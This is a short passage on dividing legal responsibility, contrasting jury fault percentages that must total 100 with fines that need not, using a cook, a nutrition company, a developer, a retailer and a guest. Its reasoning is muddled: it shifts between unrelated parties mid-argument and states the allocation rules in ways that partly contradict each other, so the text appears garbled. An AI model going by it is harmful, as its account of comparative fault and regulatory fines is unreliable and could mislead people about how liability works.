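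By the same reasoning, the nutrition company's carelessness does not make the cook's failure to read the label any less serious. It only reduces the percentage of responsibility a jury can assign to him, because the percentages on the verdict form must total 100. The cook can still be less to blame than the company, but their blame doesn't have to add up to a fixed total. Fines don't have to either, so a regulator could use them to make the developer face 75% of the expected harm and the retailer a third of it. Dividing the guest's damages couldn't do this, because those shares add up to more than 100%.
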